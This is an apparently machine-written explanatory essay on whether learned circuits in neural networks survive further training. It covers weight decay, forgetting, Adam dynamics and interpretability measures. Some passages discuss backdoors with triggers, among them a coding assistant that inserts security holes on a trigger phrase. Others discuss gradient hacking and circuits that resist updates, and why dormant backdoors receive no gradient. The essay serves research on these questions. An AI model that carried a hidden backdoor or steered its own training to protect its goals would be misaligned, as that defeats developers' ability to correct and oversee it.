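# Persistence of learned circuits through continued training, fine-tuning and regularization

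## Why it matters whether a circuit survives further training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and training is the process of adjusting them. Developers rarely train a network only once. Later stages use other data and serve other purposes, and each one alters the same values that earlier stages set. Some of the mechanisms the network has learned survive later training, some change and some disappear. Persistence is the survival of something learned early through later updates.

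Developers need further training to preserve some of what a model has learned and remove other parts. For example, they want a model to keep its grammar and knowledge when they teach it to answer questions, but to lose a bad habit when they train against it. They mostly judge the result by the model's behaviour because they cannot read its mechanisms directly, yet behaviour can change while much of the mechanism behind it stays in place. Persistence also bears on the more theoretical question of whether training could come to favour some part of a network for reasons its developers did not intend.

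### How training changes a network

The adjustable values are the network's weights, numbers that multiply signals passing from one part of the network to another. A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of these multiplications, and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next.

The loss is a single number that measures how badly the model did. For next-token prediction it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. That makes about 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 0.11 if it gave nine tenths. The training algorithm averages the loss over a batch of examples and then computes the gradient, which holds one slope for each weight: the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly and all the others stayed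 put. An update moves every weight a short way against its slope:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the length of the step. If a weight has a slope of 2 and the learning rate is 0.001, the weight falls by 0.002. Training consists of many such steps.

The formula has no term for what a weight contributed to earlier tasks. The slope comes from the current batch, so if that batch contains no French, the calculation does not take the model's French into account. Adam, a widely used variant of the procedure, also keeps running averages of recent gradients, but these do not record which skills a weight supports. The slope also describes the loss only near the present weights, so it cannot show whether a much better setting lies beyond a small rise.

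Language models usually go through this procedure in a standard order. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, and acquires most of its grammar, facts and programming ability. Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to reproduce example outputs, typically good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the updates make high-scoring outputs more likely. Fine-tuning more generally means any further training of a trained model on a smaller or different dataset, including training by outsiders who download the model. Every weight can change throughout these stages unless someone freezes part of the network.

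### What a circuit is

A trained network comes without a description of how it works. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares understanding one to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, with the weights as the machine instructions. Researchers who attempt this look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. The talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* explains circuits in terms of features, which are properties of the input that a component responds to (such as a curve or a floppy ear), and the weights that connect them. In the image-recognition network studied in *Zoom In*, for example, detectors for wheels and windows feed a detector for cars.

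In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe a circuit small enough to follow from end to end. They trained transformers, the standard architecture of language models, on Python code and kept most of the weights at exactly zero to make the remaining connections easier to understand. A Python string may open with a single or a double quotation mark and must close with the same kind. The circuit that predicts the closing mark begins with two neurons in the model's earliest layers. The "quote detector" is positive at an opening mark of either kind, while the "quote type classifier" is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Much later in the network, an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier positions in a text to later ones, uses the detector's signal to find the opening mark. It then copies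 the classifier's signal to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and the channels that carry signals in and out of them) and 9 edges, each of which is a single nonzero weight.

Gao and colleagues run two tests to show that these nodes are the circuit for the task. They freeze every node outside the circuit at its average value and check that the model still closes strings correctly. Then they freeze the circuit's own nodes, leave the rest running, and check that the model loses this ability. A claim that a circuit has survived further training needs similar evidence, since a few familiar-looking weights do not show that the model still performs the computation.

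A circuit's components can also have connections outside the circuit. Even in a model built to be tidy, the two neurons and the attention channels in the string example have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. In general, as *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes, the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. An update that improves one computation may therefore improve or damage another merely because the two share weights.

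### Weight decay, pruning and backdoors

Not every change to a weight comes from the gradient. Weight decay is a rule that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update, whatever the data. In its common form the update becomes

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L(θ)

where λ sets the strength of the decay. Developers use it to stop weights from growing large in order to fit accidents of the training data, and a side effect is that any weight which the gradient never pushes back up drifts towards zero.

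Pruning deletes weights or units, usually because they are small or because the loss barely changes without them. Developers prune a model to reduce the computing resources it needs to run. Researchers also prune to find circuits, as Gao and colleagues did when they deleted nodes until only those needed for the task were left. If importance is measured on a set of test inputs, a mechanism that none of those inputs activate will look dispensable.

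A backdoor is a behaviour trained to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a coding assistant might write sound programs unless the request contains a certain phrase, in which case it writes a program with a security hole. Researchers plant backdoors because they then know exactly which behaviour to look for after further training, and because the behaviour rarely appears on ordinary training data, which lack the trigger.

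### Could training favour a part of a network?

Some writers on AI safety suppose that training could favour parts of a network that pursue goals of their own. This differs from a better-known idea in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which considers networks that are optimizers, meaning that they search internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the network. That objective need not match the one used in training. For example, an agent trained to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and good performance in training does not show which. But Hubinger and colleagues state explicitly that their "mesa-optimizer" is the network as a whole, not a subagent inside it, so the claim that parts of networks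 acquire goals needs further support.

The LessWrong essay *Selection processes for subagents* proposes some reasons why separate subagents might develop. One is a shortage of time. An animal that meets a predator must fight or flee, but which is better depends on the predator's strength, which the animal learns only at the last moment. If each plan takes a lot of work to compute, the best arrangement may be two planning modules that run in parallel, with a late switch between them. A network that must finish its calculation within a fixed number of layers is under a comparable constraint. Another reason is changing demands. If the environment varies one goal but not another, separate mechanisms for each may be easier to reach by small steps than one mechanism that serves both. The essay presents these ideas as rough conjectures and does not treat even the existence of subagents in the human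 brain as settled.

In such stories, the parts persist because they help with the task. *Demons in Imperfect Search* describes features that persist because they steer the search itself. It pictures gradient descent as a ball rolling down a high-dimensional landscape, where the "demons" are features of the landscape that steer the ball. When two bumps push in different directions, the ball ends up beside the one that steers it more effectively. Over a long descent, it therefore tends to stay near good steerers, whether or not they lead anywhere low. The essay supports this picture with analogies from chemistry, genetics and company management, but doesn't derive the effect for neural networks. A central question in the discussion below the essay is what properties a landscape must have for the effect to occur.

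### Survival as a necessary condition

These proposals differ on why training would favour a part, but they all require the part to survive each update. This requirement does not depend on any view about goals. A part's influence is the difference it makes to the network's outputs, so a part whose removal changes nothing has none. Here, training favours a part if the part gains influence over many updates because of its effects. Each update starts from the weights the previous one left and can strengthen only what those weights contain, so if an update destroys the part, the next has nothing to build on.

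The condition is strict because small losses compound, so a circuit can fade away even if each update barely weakens it. A hypothetical circuit that keeps 99.99 per cent of its strength at each update and is never strengthened would have 37 per cent left after ten thousand updates and about 0.005 per cent after a hundred thousand.

Training could destroy a circuit and later rebuild it if the data still call for it, so circuits of that type may be common even if no single copy survives. *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution* (Thomas, Hamant and colleagues, 2026) discusses microbial communities and tumours whose organisation arises repeatedly by reassembly, without descent from an earlier whole. It adds that differences in persistence can feed cumulative change only if there is some continuity between successive states. The same seems true of networks. A circuit that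 training rebuilds from nothing each time cannot carry forward improvements made to its predecessors, so it lacks the gradual accumulation of influence that the supposition about goal-pursuing parts requires.

Survival is therefore necessary, but this argument leaves open whether it is also sufficient. A circuit might stay unchanged through a million updates without gaining any influence.

### Passive persistence and active self-preservation

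In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023) distinguish static from dynamic persistence and apply the distinction to minerals, stars and living things. A diamond in a ring is static. It lasts without doing any work, because nothing in its surroundings gives its atoms an easy way into a more stable arrangement. A campfire is dynamic, since it lasts only while its heat keeps igniting more wood.

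A circuit persists passively when nothing removes it, for example because the new data never activate it, the gradient doesn't change its weights, and weight decay is weak or absent. Active self-preservation is a stronger claim. It means that the circuit's own computation makes updates less likely to erase it. A campfire is an imperfect analogy because it feeds itself without protecting itself, but it shares the essential feature that its activity helps it continue.

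The distinction is less clear for useful circuits. If an update weakens the string-closing circuit while the model is still training on Python, the loss on strings rises and later gradients tend to repair the damage, so the circuit's computation helps maintain it. But this upkeep depends on the task and would stop if strings were removed from the data, so it would be strange to say that the circuit defends itself. The more demanding notion requires protection beyond what a circuit's usefulness explains. For example, disturbing a part might raise the loss even though the model could do the task just as well without that part.

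Elmore (2025), in *Genes did misalignment first*, makes a related distinction within gradient hacking, the possibility that a model acts to steer its own updates. A system that already has a goal may work out that training could change the goal, and act to prevent this. It would have a motive to do so. *Coalitional agency* refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that preserving one's present goals is useful to a wide range of agents, whatever the goals are. Elmore also imagines circuits that have no goal or foresight and "simply resist being rewritten", lasting only because they happen to be hard to change.

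On her account, such circuits might in time develop more elaborate ways of resisting updates, and even use goal-directed parts of the model to help. That would turn passive persistence into active self-preservation. Survival alone would not be enough for this, because some process would also have to produce more resistant variants and favor them over the rest. A circuit found intact after fine-tuning is, by itself, evidence only that it persisted. Showing that it preserved itself would require showing that its computation altered the updates it received.

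## Four things that can persist: weights, mechanism, capability and behaviour

To explain why a circuit survives training, we first have to define survival. A weight pattern persists if the weights stay close to their old values. A mechanism persists if the network still performs the same computation through the same intermediate steps, even if different components perform them. A capability persists if the network can still do the task under some suitable condition, such as with a different prompt or after a little retraining, even if it no longer does so by default. A behaviour persists if the network still gives the same kind of output, at about the same rate, on a stated set of inputs.

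If no weight in the network changes, its mechanisms, capabilities and behaviours persist too, because the network still computes the same function. A network that still shows a behaviour must have kept the capability for it. Most other inferences from one of the four to another are unreliable.

Weights are the easiest of the four to compare, because subtracting the old values from the new shows how much they changed. But the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. If a neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive, and zero otherwise, then doubling all its incoming weights and halving all its outgoing ones doesn't change what the network computes. A much smaller change to a signal that many computations share might disrupt several of them.

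### Comparing mechanisms

The usual way to check a mechanism is to search for the circuit before and after training and count the components that the two circuits share. The standard measure of this overlap is the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index of two circuits is the number of components in both divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of ten attention heads each, with eight in common, have an index of 8/12, or 0.67. Researchers compute the index for nodes or for edges.

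Moderate overlap between two circuits is a poor guide to whether they do the same thing. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) compared circuits in OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 small. One circuit produces the country that a capital belongs to, and another produces the category that a thing belongs to (diamonds are gems). Their nodes overlap by 0.58. When each circuit was run alone on the other's task, the category circuit reproduced 0.61 of the reference performance, but the capitals circuit reproduced only 0.2.

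Those last two figures are faithfulness scores. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that the circuit reproduces by itself. To measure it, Hanna and colleagues replace the signals on every edge outside the circuit with signals from a corrupted input, one that calls for a different answer, and compute

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the performance with only the circuit intact, b is the whole model's performance on the normal input, and b′ its performance on the corrupted one. A score of 1 means that the circuit accounts for all of the performance.

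One can test persistence by measuring the faithfulness of the original model's circuit in the retrained model. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) did this in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* for the ability to recall which object is in which box. They used a simpler ratio, the circuit's accuracy divided by the model's. In a version of Meta's Llama-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned on arithmetic, the old circuit answered 73 per cent of the questions correctly and the whole model 82 per cent, a ratio of 0.89. The rest of the model's accuracy must come from components outside the old circuit.

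Faithfulness also depends on how strictly the test isolates the circuit. Some tests keep every outgoing connection of the chosen components, while stricter ones keep only the chosen edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that the looser test can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Prakash and colleagues also introduced cross-model activation patching. Activation patching replaces a component's activation in one run of a network with its value from another run. In the cross-model version, the original and fine-tuned models receive the same input, and the experimenter copies an activation from the fine-tuned model into the original. If the original then does better, the rest of its network can evidently use the copied activation, so the two models represent the information similarly.

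An improvement of this kind does not show that training changed the patched component itself. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weight Patching* that a component may look important only because it passes on signals from earlier layers, so they transplant its weights instead of its activations. Patching one head at a time can also miss interactions between two heads, a problem that *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) examines. A useful control is to patch an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit and check that the effect is smaller, as *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) does throughout.

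### How much of a measured change is error

Repeating a circuit search on an unchanged model often returns a different circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) resampled the test examples 100 times and ran the search again each time, for three models and three tasks. The mean edge overlap between circuits from the same model was 0.56. In one case, changing the search settings produced a circuit with an overlap of only 0.086 with the typical one. Méloux et al. tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap under resampling exceeds 0.8.

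Resampling noise also matters for claims about fine-tuning. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their developers' instruction-tuned versions. The most important heads overlapped by 0.60 to 0.82, and the 50 most important edges by 0.39 to 0.61. Méloux and colleagues found an edge overlap of about 0.56 from resampling without any training, but they used different models and circuit sizes, so their noise can't simply be subtracted from these results. The edge overlap also depends on the cut-off. For the Qwen model, it was 0.67 for the top 10 edges and 0.35 for the top 1,000.

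Prompt wording can also make a circuit falsely appear to have changed. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) tested GPT-2 small on one task, subject-verb agreement, using several sentence templates. The circuits formed two groups with almost no overlap between them. Anyone who used one template before training and another afterwards could wrongly conclude that training had replaced the whole circuit. The split seems to reflect a real difference in how the model handles the templates, unlike the resampling noise, which Wu and colleagues reduce with a better scoring method.

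Overlap can also be low when the mechanism has not changed. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using common words for some extractions and rare words for others. Repeated extractions under the same condition overlapped by 0.80 in the smallest model but 0.39 in the largest. Edges that appeared only in the rare-word circuit helped with common words almost as much as with rare ones. In all but the smallest model, the core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuit's performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow two different rules, and the tests distinguished the rules.

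Overlap is even lower for finer components. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) reports that 200-neuron circuits in base and instruction-tuned models shared only 17 to 58 neurons, a Jaccard index of about 0.04 to 0.17, although the circuits stayed concentrated in the same layers. The paper describes the circuit as having been replaced. Before accepting that, I would want to know how many neurons two searches of the same model share, and whether the old circuit still works in the new model.

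### The same algorithm in different heads

The most detailed record of a mechanism outlasting its components comes from Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved 154 checkpoints of each during pretraining on about 300 billion tokens. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed four tasks through these checkpoints:

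- indirect object identification: completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary"
- gendered pronouns: choosing "he" or "she" to refer to a person named earlier
- greater-than: giving a war that began in 1732 an end year later than 1732
- subject–verb agreement: following "The keys on the cabinet" with "are"

The researchers measured performance in models with up to 12 billion parameters (adjustable values) and searched for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that reproduced at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

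The abilities appeared after similar amounts of text in models of different sizes, and performance then mostly held steady or improved, but the attention heads responsible for it changed. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 began to act as a "name mover" after about 4 billion tokens, copying the correct name to the end of the sentence. It abruptly stopped at about 30 billion tokens, and other heads copied the name instead. Late in training, the main "successor head", which raises the probability of the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, lost that function just as a head in another layer gained it. Circuit sizes also fluctuated, and the pronoun circuits changed considerably even late in training.

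To test whether the algorithm had also changed, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the finished model identifies the indirect object. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, and others use this to steer the "name mover" heads away from it. The name movers then copy the remaining name, while "copy suppression" heads lower the probability of the repeated one. For each step, the researchers measured the effect of disabling the heads that should matter, as a fraction of the effect of disabling every component that could influence the step. The ratios were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that produce the final answer. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the ratios did not shift dramatically once the circuit had formed.

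Search noise may explain some of the turnover in circuit membership. It is less likely to explain the exchange of functions between heads, because separate tests of what each head does also found this exchange. The conclusion about the algorithm is narrower than the paper's title suggests, since it rests on one simple task in one family of models. Pretraining also kept supplying text that makes the skill useful, so the study did not test what happens when such text disappears.

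Later work partly confirms the pattern. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) compared Pythia models trained from different random starting weights. Heads that attend to the previous token appeared after roughly 2 billion tokens in nearly every model, but their positions in the network varied more than their timing. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) complicates the pattern with results from OLMo-2, another open model family. In both models tested, disabling the heads that detect repeated tokens removed the copying of repeated labels at every checkpoint. On prompts where each label occurred only once, disabling them made the 7-billion-parameter model give a label more often early in training and less often by the end. So a group of heads can keep one function while its effect on another reverses. The Pythia model tested could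 not have shown this reversal because it performed at chance on the task at every checkpoint.

### When the behaviour goes and the capability stays

The rate of a behaviour is the share of test inputs on which it appears, so it depends heavily on the choice of inputs. Pandere and colleagues gave models a false statement, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, then asked them to complete a sentence about his sport. The base models completed the sentence in line with the false statement on 65 to 87 per cent of prompts, and the instruction-tuned versions on only 22 to 37 per cent. When a longer passage made the same claim with invented supporting details, the tuned models followed it 88 to 99 per cent of the time. An evaluator who used only the short statements would conclude that the behaviour had mostly gone, even though the models could still use a fact from the prompt over what they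 had learned. The mechanism also remained active, since suppressing five of the heads that favour the prompt made both base and tuned models follow it less.

In this case a different prompt was enough to reveal the capability. When no prompt does, researchers can look for traces of it with a linear probe, a classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of activations. A probe might show, for example, that the activations still indicate whether a string opened with a double quotation mark. But as Tigges and colleagues note, probes can detect information that the model never uses, so a successful probe does not prove that the model can still close the string.

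Relearning speed is a more practical test. Researchers retrain the network on the lost task and count the updates it needs to regain its old performance, then count how many a comparable network that never learned the task needs to reach the same level. If the first needs 50 updates and the second 1,000, something useful has survived. It might be an intact circuit behind a wrapper, or only some features that make the circuit easy to rebuild. The choice of comparison network matters, because one with poorer general training would learn slowly for reasons unrelated to the lost skill.

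### When the weights stay and the input changes

A circuit can fail even though its own weights are unchanged, if something it depends on changes. In the string-closing circuit, suppose an update reversed the sign of the neuron that distinguishes double from single quotation marks but did not change the attention head that copies the neuron's signal. The head would still find the opening mark and copy the signal, but the model would close strings with the wrong mark. Someone who had defined the circuit as the head alone would report that its weights and mechanism persisted while the behaviour was lost, whereas someone who had included the neuron would report a broken circuit.

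Patching can locate a fault of this kind. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) tested a model that had learned two copying rules. Flipping the labels in the prompt made its answers less accurate. Giving one attention layer the keys and values from the original prompt, which determine where attention goes and what it copies, restored accuracy on one of the rules to its original level. No weights changed, so the layer had been able to do its part all along and had lacked only the right input. However, this failure came from changing the prompt, and the experiment does not show how often training causes such failures.

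### Which kind of persistence selection needs

Anyone who argues that training selects for parts of a network must specify which of these things has to last. The case for behaviour is that the loss, like the reward in reinforcement learning, depends only on the network's outputs. A mechanism that never affects an output during training cannot gain influence by being useful. On this view, the turnover of attention heads in Pythia matters little, because the behaviour kept helping the model predict the data, and it persisted.

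But the next update depends on how a network produces its outputs, as well as on the outputs themselves. Doubling the neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves every output and the loss unchanged, but it doubles the gradients on the outgoing weights, because the signal they multiply is twice as strong. A behaviour's rate may also stay steady because its circuit has lasted, and so kept its earlier gains, or because training keeps rebuilding the circuit.

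I think influence can accumulate gradually only if the mechanism persists, while behaviour explains why a mechanism might gain influence. The weights themselves can change. A capability that training can quickly restore may not be enough, since the restored circuit could be new. Even the Pythia result doesn't fully establish that a mechanism persisted. The name-moving step survived the loss of a head that had performed it, but Tigges and colleagues leave open how other heads came to compensate. If those heads compensated only because the skill still helped predict the text, the algorithm was partly rebuilt, and nothing specific to the old head need have been passed on.

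## What a single training update does to an existing circuit

The formula for a training update has no term for existing circuits, so an update's effect on a circuit depends on how the update's direction in weight space relates to the directions to which the circuit's behaviour is sensitive.

### The first-order rule

Let N be the loss on the new data and O the loss on inputs that test the old behaviour. For the string-closing circuit, O would be the loss on closing quotation marks. If every weight moves a little, O changes by roughly the sum, over all weights, of the slope of O times the distance moved. Plain gradient descent moves the weights by −η∇N, so

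ΔO ≈ −η(∇O · ∇N)

The dot product multiplies the two slopes for each weight and adds up the results. Suppose a network has two weights, with ∇O = (2, 1) and ∇N = (1, −3). The products are 2 and −3, which sum to −1, so at a learning rate of 0.01 the old loss rises by about 0.01. The change to the first weight helps the old behaviour, but the change to the second harms it more.

If the dot product of the old behaviour's gradient and the new task's gradient is positive, the update strengthens the old behaviour. If it is zero, the update does not change the behaviour, and if it is negative, the update weakens it. Gradient compatibility is the degree to which an update that helps the new task also helps, or at least does not harm, the old behaviour. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay* (2025) states the rule using the cosine of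 the angle between the two gradients, which has the same sign as the dot product. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) applies the rule to language models learning new knowledge. It concludes that the examples a model has mastered are easiest to forget when their gradients point most strongly against the new ones.

A dot product of zero can mean that training on the new data changes no weight the old behaviour depends on. It can also mean that helpful and harmful weight changes cancel, in which case the circuit changes even though O does not. The rule describes only behaviour, so an update that builds a second route to the same answer lowers O without strengthening the original circuit. To track the circuit itself, one can replace O with a measure of the circuit's contribution to the output, and the derivation stays the same.

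The rule also explains why it helps to mix old data into the new, a method called replay. If training adds λ times the old loss to the new one, the change becomes

ΔO ≈ −η(∇O · ∇N + λ|∇O|²)

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. The model lost each task as it learned the next, but kept them all when it also trained on examples of the earlier tasks that it had generated itself.

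### An example with two weights

Training the model y = u·x1 + v·x2 on the input (0, 1) with target 1 can leave u = 0 and v = 1. If the new data contain only the input (1, 0), only weight decay can change v. The gradient of the loss for each weight is proportional to the error times that weight's input, and the input to v is zero.

Now let the new input be (1, 0.5) with target 0. The model outputs 0.5, so the squared loss is 0.25 and its gradient is (1, 0.5). Each update moves u twice as far as v. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first update gives u = −0.1 and v = 0.95. Training ends at u = −0.4 and v = 0.8, where the two contributions to the output, −0.4 and 0.4, cancel. Training ends there because, when many settings of a linear model fit the data, gradient descent converges to the one nearest its starting point. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron,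 Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) uses this general fact.

The model's output on the new input has fallen to zero, but four fifths of the old path remains. The weight u acts as a wrapper, a small learned change that masks an older capability and leaves it largely intact. Resetting u to 0 would return the output to 0.4; it was originally 0.5. Once the error is zero, the gradient for both weights is also zero, so further training on this input would leave v at 0.8.

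The more active the old path is on the new data, the less of it survives. For a new input (1, a) with target 0, v ends at 1/(1 + a²). That is 0.99 when a is 0.1, but only 0.2 when a is 2, because a strongly active path absorbs most of the correction. When a is 0.5, the setting u = −0.5, v = 1 would satisfy both tasks perfectly, but it lies slightly further from the start than the solution gradient descent reaches, and nothing in the new data steers training toward it.

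### Where the rule breaks down

In this example the rule fails at the very first update. The old loss, (v − 1)², starts at its minimum, where its gradient is zero, so the rule predicts no change. In fact v falls to 0.95 and O rises to 0.0025. The missing part comes from curvature:

ΔO ≈ −η(∇O · ∇N) + ½η²(∇Nᵀ H ∇N)

Here H is the Hessian of O, which measures how quickly each slope of O changes as each weight moves. By the second update the weights have left the minimum, so O has a slope and the rule's error is smaller than it was at the minimum. The rule predicts a rise of about 0.0038, and the actual rise is about 0.0052.

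Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, found the same failure in deep networks. The old task's gradient predicted little of the later rise in that task's loss, and sometimes predicted a fall. Adding curvature to the prediction accounted for the early part of the rise. Random changes to the weights caused almost no forgetting, but the new task's updates lay disproportionately along the few directions in which the old task's loss curved most, with nearly 10 per cent of the update along 0.06 per cent of the directions.

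This happened even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of text. Peng and colleagues attribute this to weight matrices that, after training, transmit signals mainly along a few directions. The old task's sensitivities and the new task's gradients both pass through these matrices, so the two are likely to align. The proof covers only linear networks, but the experiments suggest that training on unrelated data disturbs an old circuit more than one might expect.

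Curvature matters more for large steps because its term grows with the square of the learning rate. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) proves a bound on the forgetting per update with the same two parts, one proportional to the learning rate and one to its square. Halving the learning rate halves the first-order damage per step, but training then needs about twice as many steps, so the total first-order damage stays roughly the same and only the damage from curvature shrinks. This may be why Marek and colleagues found that lower learning rates reduced forgetting with diminishing returns.

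Both gradients change during training, so the rule has to be reapplied at each step. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) bounds forgetting in this way, using the dot products accumulated over training plus a term in the squared learning rates. Predicting a whole run in advance is much harder. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned language models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and keeps the original weights fixed. Their first-order model predicted how small changes to the weights affected individual facts, with a correlation of 0.974 to 0.998.

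Still, five preregistered predictions of forgetting that they based on this model failed. In one language model, Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had checked the predictions on. They were more successful at identifying facts that would not be forgotten. For each fact, they estimated how much its sensitivity to updates changed during a trial run, and whether that change could close the gap between the right answer and its nearest rival. When it could not, the language model never forgot the fact in 44,976 checks across repeated runs.

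### Adam and the size of small gradients

Adam, the optimizer behind most language models, bases its steps on its running averages and not on the current gradient alone. With m as the average of a weight's recent gradients and s as the average of their squares, the weight moves by

Δθ = −η m / (√s + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸. If a weight's gradient is steady at 0.01, then m and √s are both about 0.01, and the weight moves by about η. If the gradient is steady at 0.000001, the weight still moves by about η. A small gradient that keeps its sign therefore has as much effect as a large one, while a gradient that keeps changing sign mostly averages out. The first-order rule still applies if it uses the movement that Adam makes: ΔO ≈ ∇O · Δθ.

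Adam's momentum term, m, includes older gradients, so an update can harm a behaviour that the current gradient would preserve. In *A Step Towards Forgetting*, Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) trained three small language models to label the sentiment of film reviews and then the topics of news stories. They split each Adam update into the parts due to the current batch and to stored gradients. In all 13 runs analysed this way, the stored gradients on balance pushed probability away from the old answers, and the current gradients pushed it back. The harm came mainly from gradients at least five updates old. In one run, the stored gradients added 11.2 nats (units of loss measured with natural logarithms) to the part of the old task's loss caused by this shift in probability, and the current gradients removed 2.7.

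When the researchers erased the stored average partway through training on the new task, the final loss on the old task was lower in all six Adam trajectories. Some of that benefit depended on how much of the new task the model had learned. For Pythia, the mean improvement was 0.127 nats when runs were compared after equal numbers of updates, but at most 0.026 nats when they were compared at equal loss on the new task.

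Ruscio and colleagues also checked single updates to Pythia and SmolLM2. Their sample included 19 large rises in the old loss, and first-order effects accounted for most of the increase in 17 of them. This is compatible with Peng and colleagues' finding, because Peng and colleagues predicted the whole change from the old task's minimum, whereas Ruscio and colleagues recalculated the gradient at each update.

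A circuit's chance of surviving an update also depends on the optimizer. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) fine-tuned small models pretrained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. At equal loss on the new data, methods based on Muon, which evens out the size of an update across the directions of a weight matrix, caused 1.6 to 2.1 times as much forgetting as AdamW. Part of the difference may come from switching optimizers after pretraining, so the result does not show that Muon causes more forgetting in general.

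### When a part receives no gradient

The gradient for a connection is the product of the signal entering it and the error signal at the receiving unit, which measures how the loss would respond to a change in that unit. If either is zero, the gradient is zero. The weight v had no gradient on (1, 0) because its input was zero. A circuit can likewise receive no gradient if nothing in the new data activates it. Such a circuit is called dormant, meaning that it is intact but inactive on the current training inputs. A backdoor whose trigger never appears in the new data is a likely example.

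A unit can also block the error signal. A ReLU unit outputs zero unless its weighted input is positive, and it is dead if that input is negative on every training example. Its output and slope are then both zero, so neither its incoming nor its outgoing weights receive a gradient. A saturated unit's output has levelled off at some other value, such as 1. Its incoming weights receive almost no gradient, but its outgoing weights can still change. In either case, an update to an earlier layer may end this protection by changing the unit's inputs.

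Two duplicate units, with the same incoming and outgoing weights, receive identical gradients. Each update therefore changes both by the same amount and does not separate them.

Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, use these cases to explain loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn new tasks after long training. They prove that weight settings with persistently saturated units, or with duplicate units, form regions that gradient descent does not leave. At every point in such a region, the gradient points along the region, so a gradient step stays inside it. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) gives a related account, in which exchanging two identical units leaves the network unchanged, so both units receive the same gradient under any loss function.

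Joudaki and colleagues enlarged trained networks by copying their units, then continued training. The copies kept matching under plain gradient descent and Adam, but diverged under dropout, which randomly silences units during training. Random noise also made them diverge. In simple networks, a single update with noise 1 per cent the size of the gradient was enough to start this. Vision transformers, however, stayed close to the state in which the copies match after a small disturbance. Weight decay can also break some of the symmetries between copies.

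*Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that near-duplicate units, not only exact duplicates, may fail to separate even when a new task rewards it. In its model of two ReLU units, the incoming weights point in directions separated by a small angle δ, in radians. The units disagree about whether to fire on a fraction δ/π of inputs, and only those inputs drive them apart. At an angle of 0.0001, that is about one input in 31,000. On the rest, weight decay draws the units closer together, which makes disagreements even rarer. In one simulation, gradient descent on the full distribution separated the units, but four runs with batches of 16 never sampled an input on which they disagreed. The model has only six weights, so how far the result applies to large networks is unknown.

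A region that traps training does not necessarily preserve the circuits in it. Two duplicate units stay alike, but training can still change what both compute. A unit that is inactive on every input keeps its weights but has no effect. A useful circuit can survive this way only if it is inactive on the new data and still works on the old data.

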